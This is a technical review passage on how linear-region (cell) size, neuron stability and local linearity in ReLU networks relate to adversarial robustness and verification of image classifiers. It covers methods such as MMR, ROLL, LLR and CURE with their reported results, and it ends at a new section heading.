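A penalty on the hidden layers' derivatives would relate more closely to cell size, because the inscribed radius depends on the gradients of the hidden neurons. *DREG* (2026) penalises derivatives layer by layer and reports consistently better performance than with a loss-gradient penalty, but this comparison does not cover cell size. The paper's explanation for the better performance is that a network can have a moderate input gradient overall while individual layers strongly amplify or distort their inputs.

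We found no papers from 2025 or 2026 that count activation patterns or linear regions under input-gradient penalties. The nearest result is for penalties on the weights. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) counts the linear regions of small networks trained to approximate mathematical test functions. Stronger $\ell_1$ weight penalties produced fewer regions, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced more. The weight penalty also increased the share of neurons that are on for every input or off for every input, and these neurons create no boundaries between regions. The counts cover the whole input domain, so we can't tell from them whether the lost boundaries were near the training data.

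## Can cells be enlarged directly, and does that make a network robust?

Unlike a penalty on the slope, the inscribed radius gives a ReLU network's biases a training signal, because it depends on the pre-activations, which include the biases. In the two-neuron network, raising the first neuron's bias from $-1$ to $-0.9$ increases the distance between $x = (1, 0.4)$ and that neuron's boundary from 0.283 to 0.354.

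Two groups built training methods on this distance at about the same time. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein wanted provable robustness (*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*), while Lee and colleagues wanted gradients stable enough to explain predictions. Both methods enlarge the cells around data considerably. But a large cell is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness, and enlarging cells mainly makes robustness easier to prove.

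### Certifying a prediction inside one cell

Write $d_B$ for the inscribed radius, the distance to the nearest cell boundary. Inside the cell the logits are affine, so the distance to the decision boundary also has a simple formula. If the network predicts class $c$, that distance is

$$d_D = \min_{s \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_s(x)\|_q}.$$

The numerator is the lead of class $c$ over class $s$ (the margin), and the denominator is the most a perturbation can reduce that lead per unit of $\ell_p$ size.

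The formula is exact if $d_D \le d_B$, because the slope at $x$ then continues all the way to the decision boundary. Otherwise, only $d_B$ is guaranteed.

In the running example, $d_D = 0.253$ is less than $d_B = 0.283$, so the smallest successful $\ell_2$ attack is the step to $(0.92, 0.64)$, where $f = 0$. We need $d_B$ to show that this step stays inside the cell, where the linear formula used to compute $d_D$ is exact. Knowing only $d_B$ would not guarantee any robustness, because the prediction can change inside a cell.

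Croce and colleagues tighten the guarantee by counting only boundary points within the valid range of pixel values, which raises the lower bounds by 20% on average. When a cell boundary is nearer than the decision boundary, they also check the cell on the other side. Crossing the boundary flips one neuron, so they recompute the affine function and test whether the prediction changes in that cell within the distance of the next boundary. They repeat this for at most five neighbouring cells.

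### Maximum margin regularisation

The training method of Croce and colleagues penalises both distances when they are too small:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $\bar d_D$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, negative if the network misclassifies $x$. Each term is a hinge function that falls as the distance grows and stays at zero once the distance reaches the threshold $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$. With both thresholds at 0.4, the penalty at $x = (1, 0.4)$ is $0.29 + 0.37 = 0.66$. For a misclassified input, the second term is always greater than 1.

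Penalising only the nearest boundary would move only one neuron's boundary at a time, so the first term averages over the $k_B$ nearest boundaries. During training, $k_B$ falls from 10% to 2% of the number of hidden neurons (from about 102 to about 20 in a network with 1,024). The second term averages over as many decision boundaries as there are classes. The best thresholds for the two terms were usually equal, at 1.5 to 2 times the perturbation budget used for testing.

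Croce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and bounded each network's robust error, the share of test images that some permitted perturbation can cause it to misclassify. Attacks give a lower bound, since every successful attack is an error. Images without a formal proof of robustness might be vulnerable, so counting them all as errors gives an upper bound. The table shows both bounds, in per cent, for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

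| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MMR | MMR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 74.0–100 | 3.0–100 | 6.0–6.0 | 3.6–3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 96.0–100 | 21.5–73.0 | 33.2–33.6 | 26.6–30.7 |
| Traffic signs | 4/255 | 63.0–99.5 | 29.5–81.0 | 49.5–49.6 | 38.3–38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.0–100 | 52.5–88.5 | 57.5–61.0 | 47.9–54.2 |

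The proofs certify no robustness for the adversarially trained MNIST network, so its true robust error could be anywhere between 3% and 100%. With MMR, it is 6.0%. But on all four datasets, attacks succeeded more often against the MMR network than against the adversarially trained one. Adding MMR to adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate only on CIFAR-10. MMR also lowered accuracy on clean images. On traffic signs, the error was 13.3%, compared with 6.8% after adversarial training.

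According to the abstract, MMR improves on adversarial training in both bounds. For these networks, the improvement is consistent only in the proven bound. The $\ell_2$ results are more favourable, but mixed. In a network with one hidden layer, the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 on MNIST after MMR and 1.23 after adversarial training, but on Fashion-MNIST it needed 0.85 after MMR and 1.00 after adversarial training.

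To test more directly what the cells contribute, Croce and colleagues removed the first hinge and penalised only the distance to the decision boundary in six fully connected networks. They compared the average $\ell_2$ distance within which they could prove that the prediction stays constant with the average distance at which an attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Proven distance, both terms | Proven distance, decision term only | Attack distance, both terms | Attack distance, decision term only |
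|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

The cell term increased the proven distance in every network, by a factor of up to five. The attack distance rose in three networks, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Pushing cell boundaries away therefore made robustness much easier to prove but did not consistently make the networks harder to attack. The paired networks had similar but not identical clean accuracy, so small differences in attack distance mean little.

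For some networks, MMR made the cells large enough to compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly. Croce and colleagues did this for 12,596 of 12,630 test images with the one-layer traffic-sign network. They could then check the well-known Carlini-Wagner attack against these exact results. Its perturbations were at least 10% too long for 2,330 images, and 235% too long in the worst case. But exact results were available for only about 11% of Fashion-MNIST images with the same architecture, and for almost none with convolutional networks.

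Most of these guarantees hold for a single norm. A follow-up, *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), adapts the regulariser to give guarantees for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$ at once.

### Enlarging cells to stabilise gradients

Lee and colleagues train on the cell boundaries alone. Their first objective rewards a large inscribed $\ell_2$ radius:

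$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f(x), y) - \lambda \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2} \Big].$$

This is hard to optimise because only the nearest boundary matters for each input, and the ratio grows without limit as the gradient in the denominator approaches zero.

Their solution uses the fact that scaling up a neuron's weights and bias, and scaling down its output weights to match, changes neither the function nor the boundary. They can therefore require $|z_j| \ge 1$ at every training input without excluding any function, provided that no training input lies on a boundary. The distance from a training input to a neuron's boundary is then at least $1/\|\nabla z_j\|_2$, so a small gradient guarantees a large distance.

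Lee and colleagues then turn the requirement into a hinge penalty and replace the reciprocal with the squared gradient length:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{\lambda}{|I|} \sum_{j \in I} \Big( \|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2^2 + C \max\big(0,\, 1 - |z_j(x)|\big) \Big) \Big].$$

This is the ROLL loss, short for robust local linearity. The set $I$ contains the neurons with the largest penalties at $x$, and $C$ sets the weight of the hinge. For the best MNIST networks, $I$ included every neuron.

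Unlike the radius, this penalty changes when a neuron is rescaled, so a network could reduce it without moving any boundary. With $C = 1$, however, rescaling can lower the first neuron's penalty no further than 0.98 at the present distance of 0.283, and no further than 0.92 at twice that distance. Moving the boundary away therefore still helps, but only slightly when the boundary is very close.

Computing every neuron's gradient takes about one forward pass per input dimension, which is too slow for training on large images. When $I$ contains all neurons, the sum of the squared gradient lengths can be split into one term per input dimension, so Lee and colleagues compute the terms for a few random dimensions and scale up their sum. This estimate is correct on average. With three of MNIST's 784 dimensions, a training step took 2.3 times as long as an ordinary one, while the exact penalty took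 21 times as long, and the results were similar.

For MNIST, they used a four-layer fully connected ReLU network. They chose two versions by validation accuracy, one as accurate as the ordinary network and one allowed to be up to a percentage point less accurate.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Median $\ell_1$ radius | Median $\ell_2$ radius | Linear regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
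| Ordinary | 98 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, $C = 0.25$ | 98 | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, $C = 1$ | 97 | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

Lee and colleagues describe the gains as about tenfold and thirtyfold, which fits the $\ell_1$ radii. The median $\ell_2$ radius grew more, by factors of about 15 and 50. The cells are still small compared with an attack. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 2.8, over 90 times the largest median in the table. A recurrent network that identified speakers showed gains of about fourfold at equal accuracy and twentyfold when accuracy was one percentage point lower, though Lee and colleagues tuned its settings on the test data.

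In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contain several test images, including visually similar digits such as 1 and 7. When the network classifies both correctly, the decision boundary must run through the region they share. Although that region is large, its size does not stop an attack from turning one digit into the other.

For larger images, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, which contains photographs in 256 categories. Each image had about 270,000 input values, too many to compute the exact radius, so they measured how much the gradient of the correct logit could change when the image was perturbed by at most 8/256 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. They searched for the largest change with a genetic algorithm because a gradient-based search would need second derivatives, which are zero wherever they exist for a piecewise linear function.

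With the ROLL loss, the median largest change in the gradient fell by only 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. Of 1,024 images altered to distort the gradient, 40 changed their predicted label with the ROLL loss and 42 without it. This gives no sign that steadier gradients made the predictions steadier, though it doesn't test robustness against attack, because the perturbations were not designed to change the prediction.

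### A single infinite cell can be fragile

Large cells do not guarantee robustness. A linear classifier has no hidden neurons, so its only cell is the entire input space. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why linear classifiers can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Let the classifier's output be $w \cdot x + b$, with $n$ weights whose average absolute value is $m$. An attacker who may change each input value by $\varepsilon$ moves every one in the direction of the sign of its weight. The output then changes by

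$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \varepsilon m n .$$

For an MNIST image with $n = 784$, $m = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack changes the output by 3.92. If the weights all have the same size but the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total change is typically $0.25 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. A digit with an output of 3 is therefore safe from random noise but not from the attack, although no single pixel has much influence.

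Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because ReLU networks and similar models behave mostly linearly. As evidence, they showed that a single step along the sign of the gradient, with the same perturbation limit, fooled a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, on 89.4% of MNIST test images.

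The sum $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but the margin can grow too, so high dimension doesn't make every linear classifier fragile. Suppose each input has one strong coordinate, which is $1$ in class B and $-1$ in class A, and 783 weak coordinates, each $0.1$ in class B and $-0.1$ in class A. A classifier that adds up the weak coordinates has a margin of 78.3 and weights with an $\ell_1$ norm of 783, so an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 is enough to reach its decision boundary. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a margin of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, so the attacker needs a perturbation of 1. Both classifiers are linear everywhere and classify every unperturbed input correctly.

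Tanay and Griffin made a similar objection. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), they showed that some linear models are not sensitive to adversarial examples, and suggested that the vulnerable directions are those in which the data vary little. The weak coordinates in the example are such directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) examined linearity and the requirement that the class probabilities add up to one. Both seemed to raise the network's confidence on adversarial examples, but neither seemed enough on its own to explain the loss of accuracy.

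*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its adversarial copy lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper claims that this falsifies the linear explanation's main assumption. The result does show that the attack leaves the image's linear region. But the single-step attack needs only a weaker condition, that the output keeps changing roughly as the gradient at the image predicts, and counting regions can't test that.

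### Why robust networks can be more linear

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on models being "too linear, rather than too nonlinear", whereas Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are more linear around images. The two claims are compatible because they concern different distances from the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the problem as an output that keeps changing at the same steep rate over a long distance. They point out that a network with a hidden layer can be constant near each training point and still give different answers for different points, which a linear model can't do. A function that is constant around an image is linear there, with a slope of zero, and has to bend somewhere further away to reach another class. Such a network is more linear than an ordinary one near the data, which is where Roth and colleagues measured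 linearity, and less linear between classes.

Inside a cell, robustness depends on the slope relative to the margin. Halving the slope while keeping the margin the same doubles the distance to the decision boundary, as computed from the linear formula. Adversarial training could therefore make a network more linear without the linearity being what makes it robust.

### A robust prediction in a small cell

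Robustness does not require a large cell either. If we halve the two-neuron network's output weights and set its output bias to $-0.4$, the inscribed radius at $x$ is still 0.283, but the length of the smallest successful attack increases from 0.253 to 0.51. This attack ends at $(0.9, 0.9)$, on the second neuron's boundary.

The in-cell certificate doesn't capture most of this gain. The linear formula puts the decision boundary at 0.506, which is beyond the cell boundary, so the certificate guarantees only 0.283. Making the slope smaller can therefore change the certificate from exact to a loose lower bound.

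Real networks behave similarly. In the one-layer MNIST network that Croce and colleagues trained with MMR, the cell around each image guaranteed a constant prediction out to an average distance of 0.22. For nearly all of these images the cell boundary was nearer than the decision boundary, so 0.22 is essentially the average distance to the cell boundary. Checking neighbouring cells raised the guarantee to 0.29. A proof method by Wong and Kolter, which bounds the logits over the whole ball even if neurons switch inside it, guaranteed 0.69, about three times the average distance to the cell boundary.

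In the one-layer traffic-sign network, by contrast, both methods gave 0.69. The decision boundary lay inside the cell for almost every image, so larger cells alone could not have improved the result.

### Fewer switching neurons make proofs faster

Enlarging cells has a clearer benefit for formal verification, which aims to prove that no permitted perturbation changes a prediction. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) defines a ReLU as stable at an input if no permitted perturbation switches it on or off. If all ReLUs are stable, the perturbed inputs all lie within one cell, so a verifier needs to check only one affine function.

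Each unstable ReLU may force an exact verifier to consider two cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the worst-case number of cases as on the order of $2^U$ for $U$ unstable ReLUs, so stabilising ten of them reduces that number by a factor of 1,024. In the two-neuron network at $x = (1, 0.4)$, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 lets $z_1$ range from $-0.1$ to $0.9$ and $z_2$ from $0.1$ to $1.1$. Only the first neuron is unstable, because its range includes zero, so there are two cases instead of four.

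In deeper networks, deciding whether a particular neuron is stable is itself NP-hard, as *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves. Verifiers therefore compute a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on each pre-activation, and treat a neuron as stable if both have the same sign. Xiao and colleagues add a smooth penalty on these limits to adversarial training:

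$$-\tanh(1 + u\, l).$$

The penalty is smaller when $u$ and $l$ have the same sign. It is $-0.72$ for the first neuron of the example and $-0.80$ for the second. Interval arithmetic gives the limits $u$ and $l$ by computing a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so they never make an unstable neuron look stable.

Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty, allowing the verifier 120 seconds per image. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, a strong penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without it and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made MNIST verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

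| Dataset and budget | Stability penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Proven robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |

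At the largest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, the penalty nearly tripled proven accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. The network trained with the penalty is probably less robust, but the verifier could finish its proof for many more images. MMR's cell term had a similar effect.

Stability is only one property that makes a network easy to verify. Before adding the stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues removed small weights and used an $\ell_1$ penalty to push others towards zero. These two changes alone raised the share of MNIST images they could prove robust from 19% (at an hour per image) to 89% (at two minutes per image).

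MMR also speeds up verification. Croce and colleagues gave the same type of verifier up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 MNIST images. On an ordinary network it ran for almost 2,000 minutes, so it timed out on nearly every image. On MMR networks it took 35 to 79 minutes and resolved at least 99.3% of the images. At a budget of 0.1, combining MMR with adversarial training gave a proven robust error of 3.6%, compared with 5.7% for Xiao and colleagues' network of the same architecture.

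Later methods also aim to reduce the number of unstable neurons. In *Linearity Grafting* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues replace selected neurons with linear functions, which removes those neurons' boundaries. They report gains of over 30% in certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and complete verification of adversarially trained networks with 17 million parameters. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) adds a training term that rewards consistent neuron behavior under perturbation. Having fewer unstable neurons also tightens the bounds on later layers, which can show that more neurons are stable.

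*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses a different penalty, based on a neuron's distance from being stable. When $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, this distance is the smaller of $-l$ and $u$. Xiao and colleagues' penalty, which uses the product $u\,l$, can rank neurons differently. For example, it is higher for a neuron with limits $-0.1$ and $5$ (a product of $-0.5$) than for one with limits $-0.5$ and $0.5$ (a product of $-0.25$), even though the first is only 0.1 from being stable and the second is 0.5 away.

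A verifier can also use stability without retraining or altering the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the fact that a neuron may be unstable over the full set of permitted perturbations but stable over part of it. With a budget of 0.5 in the two-neuron network, both neurons are unstable. But the second neuron is always on when the first is off, so only three cases remain after the verifier splits the problem on the first neuron.

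## Can a network be almost linear around an input while crossing many cell boundaries?

A network can be almost linear around an input even when there are many cell boundaries nearby, because the position of a boundary and the change in slope there depend on different weights. An input can cross thousands of boundaries while the output stays close to a straight line, and a single boundary can bend the function more than thousands of others together. Several training methods therefore penalise the bending rather than target the cells. Adversarial training usually makes networks more linear, but training on one-step attacks can suddenly produce a strongly curved loss.

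### How much the slope changes at one boundary

Suppose an input crosses the boundary of neuron $j$ and no other neuron switches. Paths through the network that avoid neuron $j$ contribute the same to the Jacobian as before, so the whole change comes from the paths through it:

$$J_{\text{on}} - J_{\text{off}} = a_j\, (\nabla z_j)^\top .$$

Here $\nabla z_j$ is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input, and $a_j$ is the vector of derivatives of the logits with respect to the neuron's output. The product of the column $a_j$ and the row $\nabla z_j$ is a rank-one matrix whose largest singular value is $\|a_j\|_2 \|\nabla z_j\|_2$. In the two-neuron network at $x = (1, 0.4)$, the first neuron has output weight 1 and gradient $(1, 1)$. Turning it off subtracts $(1, 1)$ from the slope $(-1, 3)$ and leaves $(-2, 2)$.

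The ratio $|z_j| / \|\nabla z_j\|$ that determines the inscribed radius doesn't depend on the neuron's outgoing weights $a_j$. Training can therefore shrink these weights until crossing the neuron's boundary barely changes the network's gradient, without moving the boundary.

With one hidden layer and one output, the error of the linear prediction at a new input $x'$ has an exact formula:

$$f(x') - \big(f(x) + J(x)(x' - x)\big) = \sum_{j\ \text{switched}} a_j\, |z_j(x')| .$$

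A neuron that has turned off contributes nothing to the output, but the linear prediction still includes its negative pre-activation. A neuron that has turned on contributes $a_j z_j$, which the prediction omits. Either way the error is $a_j |z_j(x')|$, and errors with opposite signs cancel.

A network with a single input number shows how much the signs matter. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + \sum_{k=1}^{1000} a_k\, \mathrm{ReLU}(x - k/1000),$$

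and move from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the linear prediction is that the output rises by 1. The table compares two choices of the output weights $a_k$ with a network that has a single large bend.

| Boundaries between 0 and 1 | Change in slope at each | Distance from 0 to the nearest | Error of the linear prediction at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ in turn | 0.001 | 0.005 |
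| 1,000 | $+0.01$ | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 1 | $+10$ | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The network in the first row has a cell boundary 500 times closer to the input than the one in the last row, yet its linear prediction is 1,000 times more accurate. If the signs in the first row were random, the error would typically be about 0.18.

Large networks can behave like the first row even before training. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measure gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the $\ell_\infty$ cube around it. For a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights, they prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of infinitely many filters and image patches. It is close to 1 if the cube is small compared with a typical patch. But as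 the number of random filters goes to infinity, some boundary passes arbitrarily close to any image, so the cell around the image shrinks to nothing even though the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the cube.

They measured an alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18 with a budget of $8/255$. This network has about half a million hidden neurons for a CIFAR-10 image, and a random point in the cube is typically at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1 from the image, so the path between them almost certainly crosses a great many cell boundaries.

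### Region counts in trained networks

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) examined whether trained networks also have many boundaries that hardly matter. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, they compared the number of linear regions on a path with a measure of how far the function bends along it. They counted the regions by repeatedly computing and taking the smallest step that reaches the next boundary, which finds every region longer than about $10^{-6}$ along the path.

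Their measure of bending, the absolute deviation, is the area between the function and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of a segment. For logit $k$ on the segment from $x_0$ to $x_1 = x_0 + d$, it is

$$\|d\|_2 \int_0^1 \Big| f_k(x_0 + t d) - \big[f_k(x_0) + t\,(f_k(x_1) - f_k(x_0))\big] \Big|\, dt .$$

In the one-dimensional example, this area is 0.0000025 for the alternating weights and 0.83 for the weights that all have the same sign, although both networks have 1,000 boundaries.

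Gamba and colleagues measured the number of regions and the absolute deviation in an 8-layer VGG-type convolutional network and a narrow ResNet18. The measurements followed 1,024 closed paths, each traced by shifting a training image around a small circle. Across paths within one network, the rank correlation between the two measures was between $-0.15$ and $0.27$, so the number of regions is a very weak predictor of how much the network bends.

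They then compared pairs of networks in which one should be more nonlinear than the other, for example because it had to memorise wrong labels. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 paths on which each measure was higher in the network that should be more nonlinear.

| Network expected to be more nonlinear | Compared with | Architecture | Higher absolute deviation (%) | More regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
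| 20% noisy labels | Clean labels | VGG | 100 | 0 |
| 20% noisy labels | Clean labels | ResNet18 | 100 | 95 |
| No data augmentation | Augmentation | VGG | 98 | 66 |
| No data augmentation | Augmentation | ResNet18 | 100 | 3 |
| Trained | Untrained | VGG | 100 | 100 |
| Trained | Untrained | ResNet18 | 100 | 79 |

Noisy labels lowered the region count on almost every path in one architecture and raised it on most paths in the other. The absolute deviation rose in both architectures.

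Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. The test error first fell, then rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit every label, then fell again. The absolute deviation also peaked at that width. In wider networks it declined while the number of regions kept rising, which means neighbouring regions became more alike.

Like the deviation that Roth and colleagues measured, the absolute deviation shrinks with the network's outputs, which could explain some of the decline in wide networks. Region counts are a poor guide to linearity however the deviation is scaled, because they move in opposite directions in two architectures. These networks had ordinary training, but the same geometry allows Roth and colleagues' flat deviation curves to coexist with very small cells.

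### Training for a straight loss

If boundaries can be harmless, one can train a network to be nearly linear without trying to enlarge its cells. Qin and colleagues start from a bound on how much a perturbation can change the loss:

$$|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation. The bound holds however many neurons switch within the budget.

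For the two-neuron network at $x = (1, 0.4)$, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, $\gamma$ is 0.117. The predicted worst rise in loss is 0.310 and the actual one is 0.427. The difference equals $\gamma$, so the bound is exact here. The attack stays inside the cell, so $\gamma$ comes entirely from the curvature of the classification loss.

Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) puts both terms of the bound into the training objective:

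$$\ell(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\, |\delta_{\text{LLR}} \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| ,$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. Each training step runs a few rounds of PGD to find it.

A small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term. Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, Qin and colleagues show that for the softmax loss $|\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)|$ is at most about $\sqrt{2\gamma / p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The softmax loss curves when the logits change relative to one another, so it can be nearly linear over the whole ball only if it is also nearly flat. In their experiments, penalizing $\gamma$ alone gave 49.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the gradient term raised this to 51.13%. The gradient term had a larger effect on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy under attack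 from 41.30% to 47.00%.

They were motivated by a drop in $\gamma$ of about two orders of magnitude when adversarial training used four or more PGD steps instead of one or two. Robustness changed just as abruptly. Under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, accuracy was 0% for networks trained with one or two steps, and 45.91%, 46.03% and 46.14% for those trained with 4, 8 and 16. Once the loss is straight enough for the training attack to work, further steps add almost no robustness.

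LLR needs fewer steps because it penalizes the curved loss surfaces that make weak attacks fail. With two PGD steps per update and only the $\gamma$ term, it reached 44.50% on CIFAR-10, while two-step adversarial training reached 0%. With one step, LLR reached only 1.60%, so one step was too few to search for the worst gap. The next table compares the full method with adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
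|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.27 | 49.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LLR | 86.28 | 52.81 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial, 30 steps | 69.20 | 39.70 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | LLR, 2 steps | 72.70 | 47.00 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial, 30 steps | 64.10 | 6.30 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | LLR, 10 steps | 51.20 | 6.10 |

Training the ImageNet network at $4/255$ took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, on the same 128 processors. The ImageNet accuracies come from only 1,000 test images, but a gap of seven points is too large to be noise. At $16/255$, LLR had no advantage and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points.

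On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, switching to a stronger attack lowered accuracy by 5.64 points after adversarial training and by 2.18 points after LLR. Qin and colleagues suggest that weak attacks may still miss some weaknesses of networks trained with standard adversarial training. The LLR networks used softplus, so they have no linear cells, but they are still close to linear around images.

### Penalising changes in the gradient

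A related method compares gradients at two points. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples for 10 or 20 epochs. This strongly reduced the curvature of the loss, meaning the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives $H$ with respect to the input.

Since the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero inside every cell, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a finite difference instead. They step a distance $h$ in a direction $z$ and compute

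$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h} .$$

In a ReLU network, the difference on the right is the sum of the slope changes at all the boundaries between the two points, plus the effect of the softmax. Slope changes that cancel each other out add nothing to this difference, even if there are many of them.

Their regulariser, CURE, penalises the squared length of this quantity. Averaging over all directions would take many backward passes, so they use directions where the curvature is known to be high. The loss gradient is a good choice, because its cosine with the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after.

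They also derive bounds that explain why curvature should matter. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, the gradient has length $g$, and the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is $\nu$. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation has length at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $g = c = 1$, this is 1 as $\nu$ approaches zero, 0.5 at $\nu = 4$ and 0.33 at $\nu = 12$. So at $\nu = 12$, a curved loss can reach the decision threshold in a third of the distance predicted from its gradient alone.

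On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$ and 20 PGD steps, CURE came within a few points of adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| Wide residual network | Ordinary | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| Wide residual network | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
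| Wide residual network | Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |

A stronger attack by Qin and colleagues lowered a published CURE network's accuracy from 39.76% to 37.57%, so most of its apparent robustness was real.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a by-product of adversarial training. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they claim, because halving the loss gradient everywhere divides the CURE penalty by four without making the loss less curved relative to its slope. The regularised network may therefore be robust partly because its loss gradient is small.

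Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks on their network. Before fine-tuning, the network correctly classified 38.0% of images under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at $4/255$, but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it correctly classified 61.0% and 56.9%. If the loss is close to linear, one step finds almost the worst perturbation, so it seems that training on one-step attacks should work nearly as well as training on PGD, with much less computation.

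### When one-step training bends the loss

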